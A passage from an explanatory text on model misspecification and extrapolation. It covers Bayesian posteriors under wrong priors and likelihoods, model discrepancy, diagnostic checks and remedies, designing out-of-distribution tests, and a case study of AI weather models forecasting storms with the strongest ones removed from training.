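$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{n/2}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{n/2}=\left(\frac87\right)^{n/2}$$

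| Tosses, half of them heads | Odds of 0.6 against 0.3 | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45.0% |
| 10 | 1.95 | 49.8% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 53.8% |
| 50 | 28 | 59.0% |
| 100 | 794 | 60.0% |

After ten tosses the prediction is almost right, but only because the odds happen to be close to 2 to 1, the ratio at which the two wrong values average to 0.5. After 100 tosses the forecaster is nearly certain of 0.6, and the error is twice what it was before the first toss.

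In general, the posterior settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.020 for a bias of 0.6 and 0.087 for a bias of 0.3, so the posterior settles on 0.6. Müller and colleagues find a similar decline in a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, which models a sudden step worse as it receives more measurements.

### Weights that the training data never tested

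As the previous section explained, the posterior is the same as the prior in any direction in which the training inputs never vary. This can greatly reduce the accuracy of a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks with weights drawn from the posterior. Most Bayesian neural networks use rough approximations to the posterior, but Izmailov and colleagues studied ones that use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes a great deal of computation and comes close to the exact posterior. On ordinary small photographs, such a network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

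Handwritten digits show the mechanism most clearly. Pixels near the border are black (value zero) in every training image, so each sampled network has random weights on them. If noise brightens those pixels when the network is used, the random weights affect its predictions.

Suppose a unit receives input from 100 such dead pixels, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 1, and each pixel now has a brightness of 0.3. Across the sampled networks, the pixels' total contribution to the unit's input has a standard deviation of $0.3\times\sqrt{100}=3$. These contributions would average to zero in a linear model, but a ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, so a unit that should output 0 outputs $3/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.2$ on average.

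Conventional training searches for the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. Under a Gaussian prior, this adds a penalty on squared weights. The data do not constrain the weights on the dead pixels, so the penalty pulls these weights to zero and the network ignores those pixels, however bright they become. Without a penalty, these weights would stay at their random starting values.

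Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to images of digits in chosen directions. Noise in the directions in which the training images varied least harmed the Bayesian network but not the conventional one, while noise in the directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. Adding fog to the images left one Bayesian network no better than guessing, but an ensemble of conventional networks remained over 90% accurate. Rotating or shifting the digits harmed the Bayesian networks much less.

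To repair the problem, Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior of the first-layer weights to

$$w\sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small number. In a direction without any variation, the variance of the weights is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the contribution of the 100 dead pixels would have a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 3. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles of conventional ones, though they still did worse than a single conventional network when the contrast of the photographs changed.

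The new prior assumes that inputs that never varied in training have almost no effect. This is sensible for border pixels, but for the farm where nobody irrigated any training field, a model with this prior would confidently predict that water makes almost no difference to the crop.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) use another method to change how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, they keep a single set of weights and multiply the signal at each hidden unit by a random number, which has much the same effect as training on corrupted images. In their comparison of two such networks, the one with more randomness gave the correct labels a higher probability on clean images and at every level of corruption.

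In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. Such a prior can make a network's predictions about irrigation suitably uncertain, but it does not supply the missing information about irrigation's effects.

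### A scientific model that leaves something out

People often trust a scientific model outside the data because its parameters have a physical meaning. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use a simple example to show how this can go wrong. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. In theory $y=\beta x$, with an efficiency $\beta$ of 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to

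$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

An analyst who forgets about friction fits a straight line through the origin. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the resulting estimates of $\beta$, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Effort in the data | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
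| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong efficiency. With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the true efficiency lies more than six standard deviations from the estimate. Even with unlimited data from that range, the fitted line predicts 11.3 units of work at an effort of 20, while the machine produces 6.5. Knowing the true efficiency would not by itself improve the prediction, because $0.65\times20=13$ is even further off.

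The difference between a scientific model and reality is called model discrepancy. In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding it to the model as an unknown function $\delta$:

$$y_i=\beta x_i+\delta(x_i)+\text{noise}$$

They gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. For the machine, this corrects predictions inside the range of the data, and they improve with more measurements. It doesn't fix extrapolation, because the data can't separate $\beta$ from $\delta$. At an effort of 4 the machine produces 2.17 units of work, which fits an efficiency of 0.65 if $\delta(4)=-0.43$ and an efficiency of 0.5 if $\delta(4)=0.17$. Far from the data, the correction returns to its prior mean of zero, so at an effort of 20 the two versions predict 13 and 10, both far too high. O'Hagan adds that the correction term widens the stated error, but it may still be too narrow.

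The analyst therefore needs to know something about the form of the discrepancy $\delta$. Friction causes no loss at zero effort, and the loss grows with effort. O'Hagan expresses this by requiring $\delta$ and its slope to be zero at $x=0$, and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors of this kind. To extrapolate, the analyst also needs to know how friction behaves at efforts that nobody has measured.

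Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, make physical parameters identifiable by fixing the average discrepancy over a chosen region, by default at zero. With unlimited data from the machine, this default gives an efficiency estimate of 0.57 if the region runs from 0 to 4, because friction makes the true average discrepancy negative. If the region runs only from 0 to 0.5, where friction hardly matters, the estimate is 0.64. A good estimate therefore depends on knowing where the scientific model is nearly right.

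The full method also allows for discrepancies that depend non-linearly on the parameters. Li and Xiong used it to predict how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to high temperatures, far beyond the training range. Its predictions were much more accurate than those of existing calibration methods.

### A wrong noise model

A model can include the correct curve and still fail because its assumptions about the noise are wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with an artificial example in which a coin toss decides how each data point is generated. If the coin lands heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ is noise around zero. If it lands tails, the point is exactly $(0,0)$. The correct curve is therefore $y=0$.

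The model is a Bayesian average over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its prior gives substantial weight to the constant ones. Its only wrong assumption is that the noise is the same at every $x$. With 100 points, about half of them at $(0,0)$, the average was a wildly bending curve, even though the points at $(0,0)$ lie exactly on the correct curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen left those points out, the same method worked very well.

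The problem arises because Bayes' rule gives more weight to predictions that make the observed data more probable, and a mixture of complicated curves can make these data more probable than the correct curve does. If the curves agree at $x=0$ and disagree elsewhere, their combined prediction is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This imitates the varying noise, which no single polynomial in the model can describe, so the predicted probabilities improve even though the predicted curve gets worse.

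In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the target depended on four inputs out of 50 or 100. Standard Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed very large samples, and more data with 100 inputs than with 50. When the noise really was constant, it performed excellently and the extra inputs did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be nasty, and that it is not yet known how often real data behave this way.

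Errors in the likelihood are in one respect more serious than errors in the prior. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that in a model with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not correct a wrong likelihood. More data also cannot correct a prior that gives the truth no weight, as with the coin.

### Looking for signs of trouble

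A prior-data conflict occurs when the data point to parameter values that the prior considers very unlikely. For a Gaussian prior with centre $m$ and spread $\tau$, and a least-squares estimate $\hat w$ with variance $v$, the modeller can compute

$$z=\frac{\hat w-m}{\sqrt{\tau^2+v}}$$

In the slope example from the previous section, the true slope was 1 and the worst prior had centre 0 and spread 0.1. With $v=0.12$ and an estimate of 1, $z$ is 2.8. If the prior were right, a gap this large would occur only about 0.6% of the time. Because the estimate varies between sets of measurements, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the conflict in about 80% of them. Wide priors rarely conflict with the data. A prior with centre 0 and spread 1 gives $z=0.9$ for the same estimate.

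For other models, the modeller simulates data from the prior and counts how often the simulated data are at least as improbable as the real data. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) explains that a check of the prior should use only a summary of the data that contains the information about the parameters, because otherwise a fault in the likelihood can look like a fault in the prior. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes a more targeted check, which treats the prior as one member of a family of priors and measures how strongly the data favour moving away from it in a chosen direction.

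*bayprior* (2026), which describes software for checking whether a prior conflicts with the data, gives the example of a clinical trial in which 18 of the first 40 patients responded to treatment. The check gave a p-value of 0.50, far above the threshold of 0.05, meaning that a result at least this surprising would occur about half the time if the prior were right. This is no reason to change the prior, but many other priors would have passed too. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) notes that when the prior does conflict with the data, even inferences that are otherwise robust to the choice of prior become sensitive to it.

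A posterior predictive check tests the fitted model as a whole by simulating new data from the posterior and comparing them with the real data. The forecaster who has concluded that the coin lands heads 60% of the time expects 60 heads in 100 tosses, and the observed 50 lie two standard deviations below that. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the gap is 6.5 standard deviations. The posterior can therefore put almost all its probability on 0.6 even when the data are clearly inconsistent with that value.

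Whether a check reveals a wrong prior depends on what the modeller compares. In the example with points at $(0,0)$, the best constant-noise model has the correct overall variance, so checking that variance would not reveal a problem. Comparing the spread of the targets at $x=0$ with the spread elsewhere would show that the noise is not constant.

Another useful check is to fit the model separately to different parts of the data. If the machine followed a straight line, every range of effort would give the same efficiency apart from noise. With 91 measurements in each range, the estimates of 0.611 for low effort and 0.528 for high effort differ by 3.7 standard errors. With 11 measurements in each, the difference between the estimates, 0.549 and 0.533, is well within the noise, so this check can easily fail to detect a missing term when the dataset is small.

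Finally, the modeller can repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and see how much the predictions change, including those at the new inputs. In the slope example, the two priors with centre 0 predict 0.04 and 0.45 on average at $x=0.5$, a difference smaller than the noise in a single measurement. At $x=10$ they predict 0.8 and 8.9. Jewson describes similar analyses for the likelihood, such as mixing the assumed noise distribution with a small share of another distribution, but says formal versions are rare.

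### Errors that no check of the data can find

Prior-data conflict checks and posterior predictive checks compare predicted targets with observed ones, so they cannot distinguish between two models that differ only at inputs without observed targets.

Checks against the training data cannot detect a wrong prior on the dead pixels' weights. If the modeller changes the prior spread of these weights from 0.01 to 100, the probability of the training data stays exactly the same, so every conflict check and every posterior predictive check on the training images gives the same result. Yet the change makes the network's response to a bright border 10,000 times as variable. These checks can also miss a false symmetry if the training data contain no case that breaks it.

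Trying other priors can reveal more, because it needs no targets at the new inputs. But the priors, like any set of rival models, may all share a mistake. For example, an analyst of the machine could try ten priors for the discrepancy, each with a different kernel but all with mean zero and a short length scale. All ten would predict that work grows in proportion to effort when effort is high.

### Choosing a remedy

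The coin shows how differently the remedies behave. The table gives the predicted chance of heads when exactly half of the tosses have landed heads:

| Method | After 100 tosses | After 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Likelihood raised to the power 0.4 | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| 1% of the prior spread evenly over all biases | 59.8% | 50.0% |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 49.5% | 49.9% |

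The second row uses a down-weighted likelihood. The modeller chooses a learning rate $\eta$ below 1 and computes

$$p_\eta(f\mid D)\ \propto\ p(D\mid f)^{\eta}\,p(f)$$

With $\eta=0.4$, 100 measurements count as 40. For the coin, this only delays the mistake. It works much better for the polynomials, where Grünwald and van Ommen chose $\eta$ by testing how well the posterior from earlier points predicted each later one. This gave a value of about 0.4 and removed most of the overfitting. When the model was correct, their method did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

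Down-weighting the likelihood gives the prior more influence, so it is the wrong remedy for a bad prior. In the slope example with centre 0 and spread 0.1, it would lower the average prediction at $x=10$ from 0.8 to 0.3, further from the true value of 10. Jewson adds that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

A mixture prior addresses the danger of excluding the truth. In the coin example, the 1% reserved for other biases grows to only about 2% after 100 tosses, but after 1,000 tosses it outweighs the two original candidates by more than 500,000 to 1. In the slope example, the modeller could give 90% of the weight to the narrow prior and 10% to one with the same centre and a spread of 1. If the estimated slope is 1, the mixture raises the prediction at $x=10$ from 0.8 to 5.1. If the estimate is 0.1, as it might be when the narrow prior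 is right, the prediction hardly changes. The main difficulty is thinking of a suitable alternative and deciding how much weight to give it.

Noise distributions with heavier tails protect an estimate against a few wild measurements. Suppose four measurements of the same quantity are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10, and the modeller assumes noise with a scale of 1. The best estimate is the average, 3.25, if the noise is Gaussian, but about 1.14 if it follows a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes large errors much more probable. Jewson cites cases in which even the Student's t does not discount outliers enough, so statisticians have proposed distributions with still heavier tails. Discounting outliers is risky for extrapolation because an outlier may be the only observation from the conditions the modeller wants to predict, rather than an instrument error.

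Robust loss functions reduce the influence of outliers in a similar way, by replacing the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. The modeller must then set the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged but makes the posterior narrower, as if there were twice as much data.

The last row of the table comes from a newer approach. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that Bayes' rule solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $Q$ over the parameters $\theta$, the ordinary posterior minimises

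$$-\sum_i\int\log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

This scores each candidate separately and then averages the scores, so with enough data the best single candidate takes all the weight. A predictively oriented posterior averages the predictions first and then scores the result:

$$-\sum_i\log\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

For the coin, the best average gives two-thirds of the weight to 0.6 and one-third to 0.3, which predicts 50%. The posterior stays close to those weights however many tosses follow. If one candidate is exactly right, the method concentrates on it, as Bayes' rule does. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the method predicts as well as standard Bayes when the model is right, and better when the model is wrong in certain ways.

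The method has several drawbacks. The posterior has no explicit formula, so the modeller needs a special sampling algorithm. A new observation also requires a new optimisation, whereas ordinary Bayes can update the old posterior. Finally, the weights no longer give the probability that each candidate is true, so someone who wants to know the coin's bias learns only that neither candidate explains the tosses alone.

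Lau and colleagues extend the approach to Gaussian processes. For the machine that switches between two unrecorded modes, their method predicts both outputs instead of a value between them. An explicit mixture of Gaussian processes could do the same, but the modeller would have to specify its components in advance. On simulated and real data, their method often gave better uncertainty estimates than standard Gaussian processes.

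These advantages apply to new cases from the training distribution. Lau and colleagues' method still uses the ordinary Gaussian process equations to get from the training inputs to a new one, so it has the same default far from the data as a standard Gaussian process with the same kernel.

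## Testing predictions beyond the training range

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random share of the data, fit the model to the rest and measure its error on the share set aside. This estimates the error on new cases from the training distribution but gives no information about $\Delta_{P\to Q}$, the extra error under a shift. For example, the two flood models that disagree only above the top of the dike have the same error on every random sample of past floods. A test of extrapolation needs cases that differ from the training data in the same way that future cases will.

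### Choosing what to hold out

The data to hold out depend on the intended use:

| Intended use | Data to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller cases than any in the data | Both ends of an input's range | The smallest and largest particles |
| Better results than any in the data | The highest target values | The strongest alloys |
| A new hospital, region or laboratory | A whole environment | All scans from one hospital |
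| Next year's cases | The latest period | Compounds added since 2018 |
| A new kind of case | A whole family | Every material that contains oxygen |

*How Far Can You Grow?* (2026) tests models that generate the atomic structure of particles. The models are trained on particles with radii between 8 and 28 ångströms. The paper measures interpolation at radii of 11 and 13, which are inside that range but absent from training, and extrapolation on both sides of the range, at 6, 7, 29 and 30. Comparing the two errors shows how much harder the task becomes outside the range. A forecaster can similarly withhold the strongest storms from training, as the next section describes.

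Holding out extreme target values tests a different kind of extrapolation, because the inputs may still resemble the training data. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) tests models on materials from the same structural groups as the training materials, but with property values outside the training range. This imitates a search for materials that outperform all known ones.

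Splitting a dataset on one variable often shifts others too. *Where the Error Lives* (2026) describes a split of a molecular dataset in which training molecules have at most 20 atoms and test molecules have at least 23. The test molecules also have a wider gap between their highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, with a median of 8.10 electronvolts compared with 6.43 in training. If a model does worse on the test molecules, the wider gap may be part of the reason, along with their size.

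Holding out the most recent data is a suitable test for a model that will predict next year's cases. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project, a database of computed material properties, could perform far worse on compounds new to the 2021 version. But recent cases are not always different from older ones. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) notes that chemists often publish on one series of related compounds for a decade, so the same series appears on both sides of the cutoff date. Holding out the most unusual molecular frameworks (scaffolds) is a stricter test, and using other laboratories' data is stricter still. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) cautions that the standard scaffold split limits leakage but doesn't fully represent how chemists will use a model.

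In *MatFold*, Witman and Schindler (2024) measured how much a model's test error depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. One of their models predicts the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal. The dataset has several examples from each crystal, so a random split puts near-copies in both sets. The random split understated the error for crystals with an unseen combination of elements by about 30%. For crystals with an unseen element, the error was about 2.5 times as high as on the random split.

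Another model predicts the energy needed to pull an electron from a surface. Its average error was 94 meV on a random split, 149 meV for unseen elements and 219 meV for unseen crystal symmetries. The atom-removal model's error, in contrast, was nearly twice as large for unseen elements as for unseen symmetries. No split is hardest for every model, so a modeller has to choose one based on the intended use.

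### A few points just past the edge

Even when the region of interest is out of reach, a modeller can sometimes take a few measurements just past the edge of the training range. Aguilar and colleagues calculate how wide this strip has to be. Suppose two candidate functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside the training window (the root-mean-square gap), and at a distance $u$ past the edge they differ by at least $ru$. If the new inputs are spread evenly over a strip of width $\delta$, the average of $u^2$ is $\delta^2/3$, so the root-mean-square gap in the strip is at least $r\delta/\sqrt3$. It is certain to reach $\varepsilon$ if

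$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt3\,\varepsilon}{r}$$

For example, two models of how far a beam bends might differ by 0.01 mm for loads up to 10 kilonewtons (kN), and by a further 0.5 mm for each kN above that. The required width is then $1.73\times0.01/0.5\approx0.035$ kN.

This width doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell which model is right, because it only makes the gap in the strip as large as the gap inside the window. Detection also depends on the noise and the number of measurements, by the same formula as inside the window. With $n_V$ measurements, noise $\sigma$ and a gap of $g$ in the strip, the best test is right with probability

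$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_V}\,g}{2\sigma}\right)$$

With noise of 0.2 mm, the beam example gives:

| Width of the strip | Gap in the strip | Measurements | Probability of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 kN | 0.01 mm | 25 | 55% |
| 0.035 kN | 0.01 mm | 8,700 | 99% |
| 0.65 kN | 0.19 mm | 25 | 99% |

Doubling the width of the tested range helps as much as quadrupling the number of measurements, so it is worth testing as far beyond the training range as is safe and affordable.

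Aguilar and colleagues tested the idea on the sine function, with four candidate ways of representing the input. Scoring the candidates just past the edge of the training window selected the sine and cosine inputs in all 300 trials. Cross-validation inside the window selected them in 81.3% of trials and chose a polynomial of degree 7 or 9 in the rest. The advantage persisted at noise levels from 0.001 to 1.

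The candidates in these trials included the right one, and the wrong ones diverged from it soon after leaving the training range. But if the beam starts to buckle at 15 kN, measurements up to 10.65 kN won't reveal it. A modeller who can't take new measurements can still create a validation strip by removing the outermost data from training. The molecular split by size does this by holding out molecules with 21 or 22 atoms for validation.

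### Accuracy on the line

A modeller with no data from outside the training distribution might pick the model with the best ordinary test accuracy. For several years the evidence seemed to support this choice. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and that the relationship was almost perfectly linear when both were plotted as $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$. Accuracy usually fell under the shift, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Researchers named this pattern "accuracy on the line" and found it on many benchmarks.

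In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that when a shift changes the proportions of two groups, plotting models' accuracy on the minority group against their accuracy on the majority group gives a curve instead of a straight line. They trained 500 models on each dataset, typically with 90% of the training examples from the majority group, and tested them on equal numbers from both groups. The curve bent more when the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority group did consistently worse on the minority group.

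If the majority group makes up 90% of the training distribution, a model with 90% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority scores $0.9\times90+0.1\times60=87\%$ in-distribution and 75% on a test set split equally between the groups. A second model, with 95% accuracy on the majority and 40% on the minority, scores 89.5% in-distribution and 67.5% on the balanced test. A modeller who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would choose the second model, which is worse for the balanced population.

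### Subsets on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such failures inside standard benchmarks, without using any group labels. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset $s$ of a chosen size $S$ on which accuracy rises least, or falls most, with in-distribution accuracy:

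$$\min_s\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big)\quad\text{subject to } |s|=S$$

Checking every subset is infeasible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The researchers computed the final correlations on models they had not used in the search.

For each dataset, the table lists the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

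| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
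| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions are the same with rank correlations, which is true for five of these seven subsets. For the other two, the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so the evidence of a reversal is weaker.

The researchers trained the chest X-ray models on four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth from a different institution. On a subset of 50,000 images, 70% of the total, the correlation was −0.83. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. The selected images also differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were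 visible. The share of images without an abnormality was almost the same, 39% compared with 38%, so label frequency doesn't explain the reversal.

Accuracy can fall on a large subset of the images while average accuracy rises. Suppose a better model loses 2 percentage points on 77% of the images and gains 30 on the others. Its overall accuracy rises by $0.23\times30-0.77\times2\approx5.4$ points.

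Any search for a negative correlation is likely to find some examples that produce one, so the result needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The negative correlation also held when the search and the final check used different families of network. Subsets of the images least like the training data usually had positive correlations, so selecting by distance from the training data would have missed the subsets with negative ones.

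The subsets show that averages can mislead, but users can't directly tell from them which future cases are at risk. Except for the X-rays, the researchers had little information for describing the subsets, and automatically generated descriptions were unreliable. Pretrained vision-language models, used without further training, kept positive correlations of 0.62 or more. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen all of the data in pretraining or none of it.

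### Noisy labels and the choice of model

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with spurious features can reverse the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When they also corrupted each label with probability 0.5, and the networks fitted every training example, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels. The same reversal occurred with coloured digits at high levels of label noise.

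To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the class. Suppose it gives a weight of size 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. In training, these features together change the score by about $0.1\times0.3\times\sqrt{100}=0.3$, which is rarely enough to overturn a score of 1. If every feature then shifts by 0.2 against the sign of its weight, a score of 1 falls by $100\times0.1\times0.2=2$ and the prediction flips. More data can make this worse, because the number of wrong labels to memorise also grows. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

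Researchers need to check whether ordinary validation still picks a good model for each kind of shift. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 networks per biological task by validation loss and by loss on shifted data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44 to 0.77 for molecular properties, even with unfamiliar molecular frameworks, but 0.19 for unseen drugs and close to zero (0.01 and −0.10) for two protein tasks.

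In one of the protein tasks, every test protein was fitter than the fittest one in training. The network that did best on these proteins was four times as wide as the one validation selected and had twice the learning rate. In 18 of 20 repetitions of the other task, no working network did better than always predicting the training average. Choosing networks by the curvature of the loss, or by a substitute that takes less compute, did not consistently help.

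### Tests that are easier than they look

A model can also pass a test of extrapolation because the test cases were not really new. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 tests that each left out a group of materials, such as all those containing one element. On one large database, a graph neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests with an unseen element, and boosted trees did so in 68%.

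Most of these predictions were interpolation. If a model describes each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, magnesium lies between elements in the training data. Li and colleagues mapped each model's representation of the materials and measured how densely the training data covered each test case. They found that 92% of the materials with five or more elements lay in well-covered regions, although earlier work had presented success on these materials as an emergent ability of large models.

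When the training set excluded oxygen, 87% of the test materials fell outside the region it covered, and the network explained almost none of their variance. More data did not reliably help in such cases. When hydrogen was excluded, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

The map is only a rough guide because its two dimensions can hide outlying points, and coverage predicted the error only on average. Still, reporting the error separately for well-covered and poorly covered cases is more informative than one overall score. *MIRAGE* (2026) recommends something similar for models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. These models are more accurate for protein families with more public data, so a single correlation mixes interpolation in familiar families with transfer to new ones.

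Test cases can also leak into a model through a pretrained component. The benchmark MassSpecGym asks models to identify molecules from mass spectra, and its test molecules are structurally very different from its training molecules. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) found that developers used components pretrained on data that overlapped with the test set. A strict split can't prevent this kind of leakage because it separates only the benchmark's own data.

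### A test plan

1. Write down the cases in which people will use the model, how far they lie from the data, and how large an error would change a decision.
2. Hold out data that differ from the training set in the same way and, if possible, by as much. Reserve part of them for a final test.
3. Remove near-copies from the training data, check what any pretrained component has seen, and measure how many test cases are well covered.
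4. Choose between candidate models on a boundary strip or a held-out environment, and check whether a random validation set would have ranked them the same way.
5. Compare the chosen model with simple alternatives, including a constant and a straight line.
6. Run the final test once. Report the error by group and by distance from the training data, and repeat the earlier tests for single cues.
7. Where the remaining candidates disagree most, collect new measurements if possible, and record the predictions first.

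Several different out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are better than one, but agreement between them can be misleading. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) explains that a generally better language model tends to score higher on every test set, so it removes the effect of in-distribution performance before correlating the scores on two OOD sets.

Passing a test supports using the model under shifts of the same kind and about the same size. When the shift is to new environments, such as hospitals, the number of environments tested matters more than the number of examples. If a model passes at all of five hospitals chosen at random, the share of hospitals where it would fail could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, since $0.55^5\approx0.05$. More scans from the same five hospitals would not lower that limit.

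The distance between a test and the training range also matters. For the machine with friction, the line fitted to efforts up to 2 has a slope of 0.605. At an effort of 3, it predicts 1.82 units of work, while the machine produces 1.70. That 7% error would pass a test that allowed 10%, but at an effort of 20 the prediction is 86% too high. A reliable prediction at 20 would need measurements much closer to that effort, or knowledge of the friction.

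## A worked case: forecasting storms and heat beyond the record

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between two ways of extrapolating. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air will change. The equations hold even for unprecedented weather, although the model has to approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud. An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. To forecast further ahead, it repeats that step. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 or earlier. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based model.

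AI weather models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on average scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, reports that the AI model GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. But the most extreme weather is so rare that it hardly affects average scores.

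### Removing the strong storms from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by hiding strong storms from FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. They trained it on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. A tropical cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens, so they removed samples in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. These samples roughly correspond to storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories.

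| Training set | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | a quarter, none with a strong storm | about as good as with the full set |
| No strong storms | all those below 988 hPa, also a quarter | storms weaken, or barely pass 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in one ocean basin (two sets) | those below 988 hPa in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic | storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

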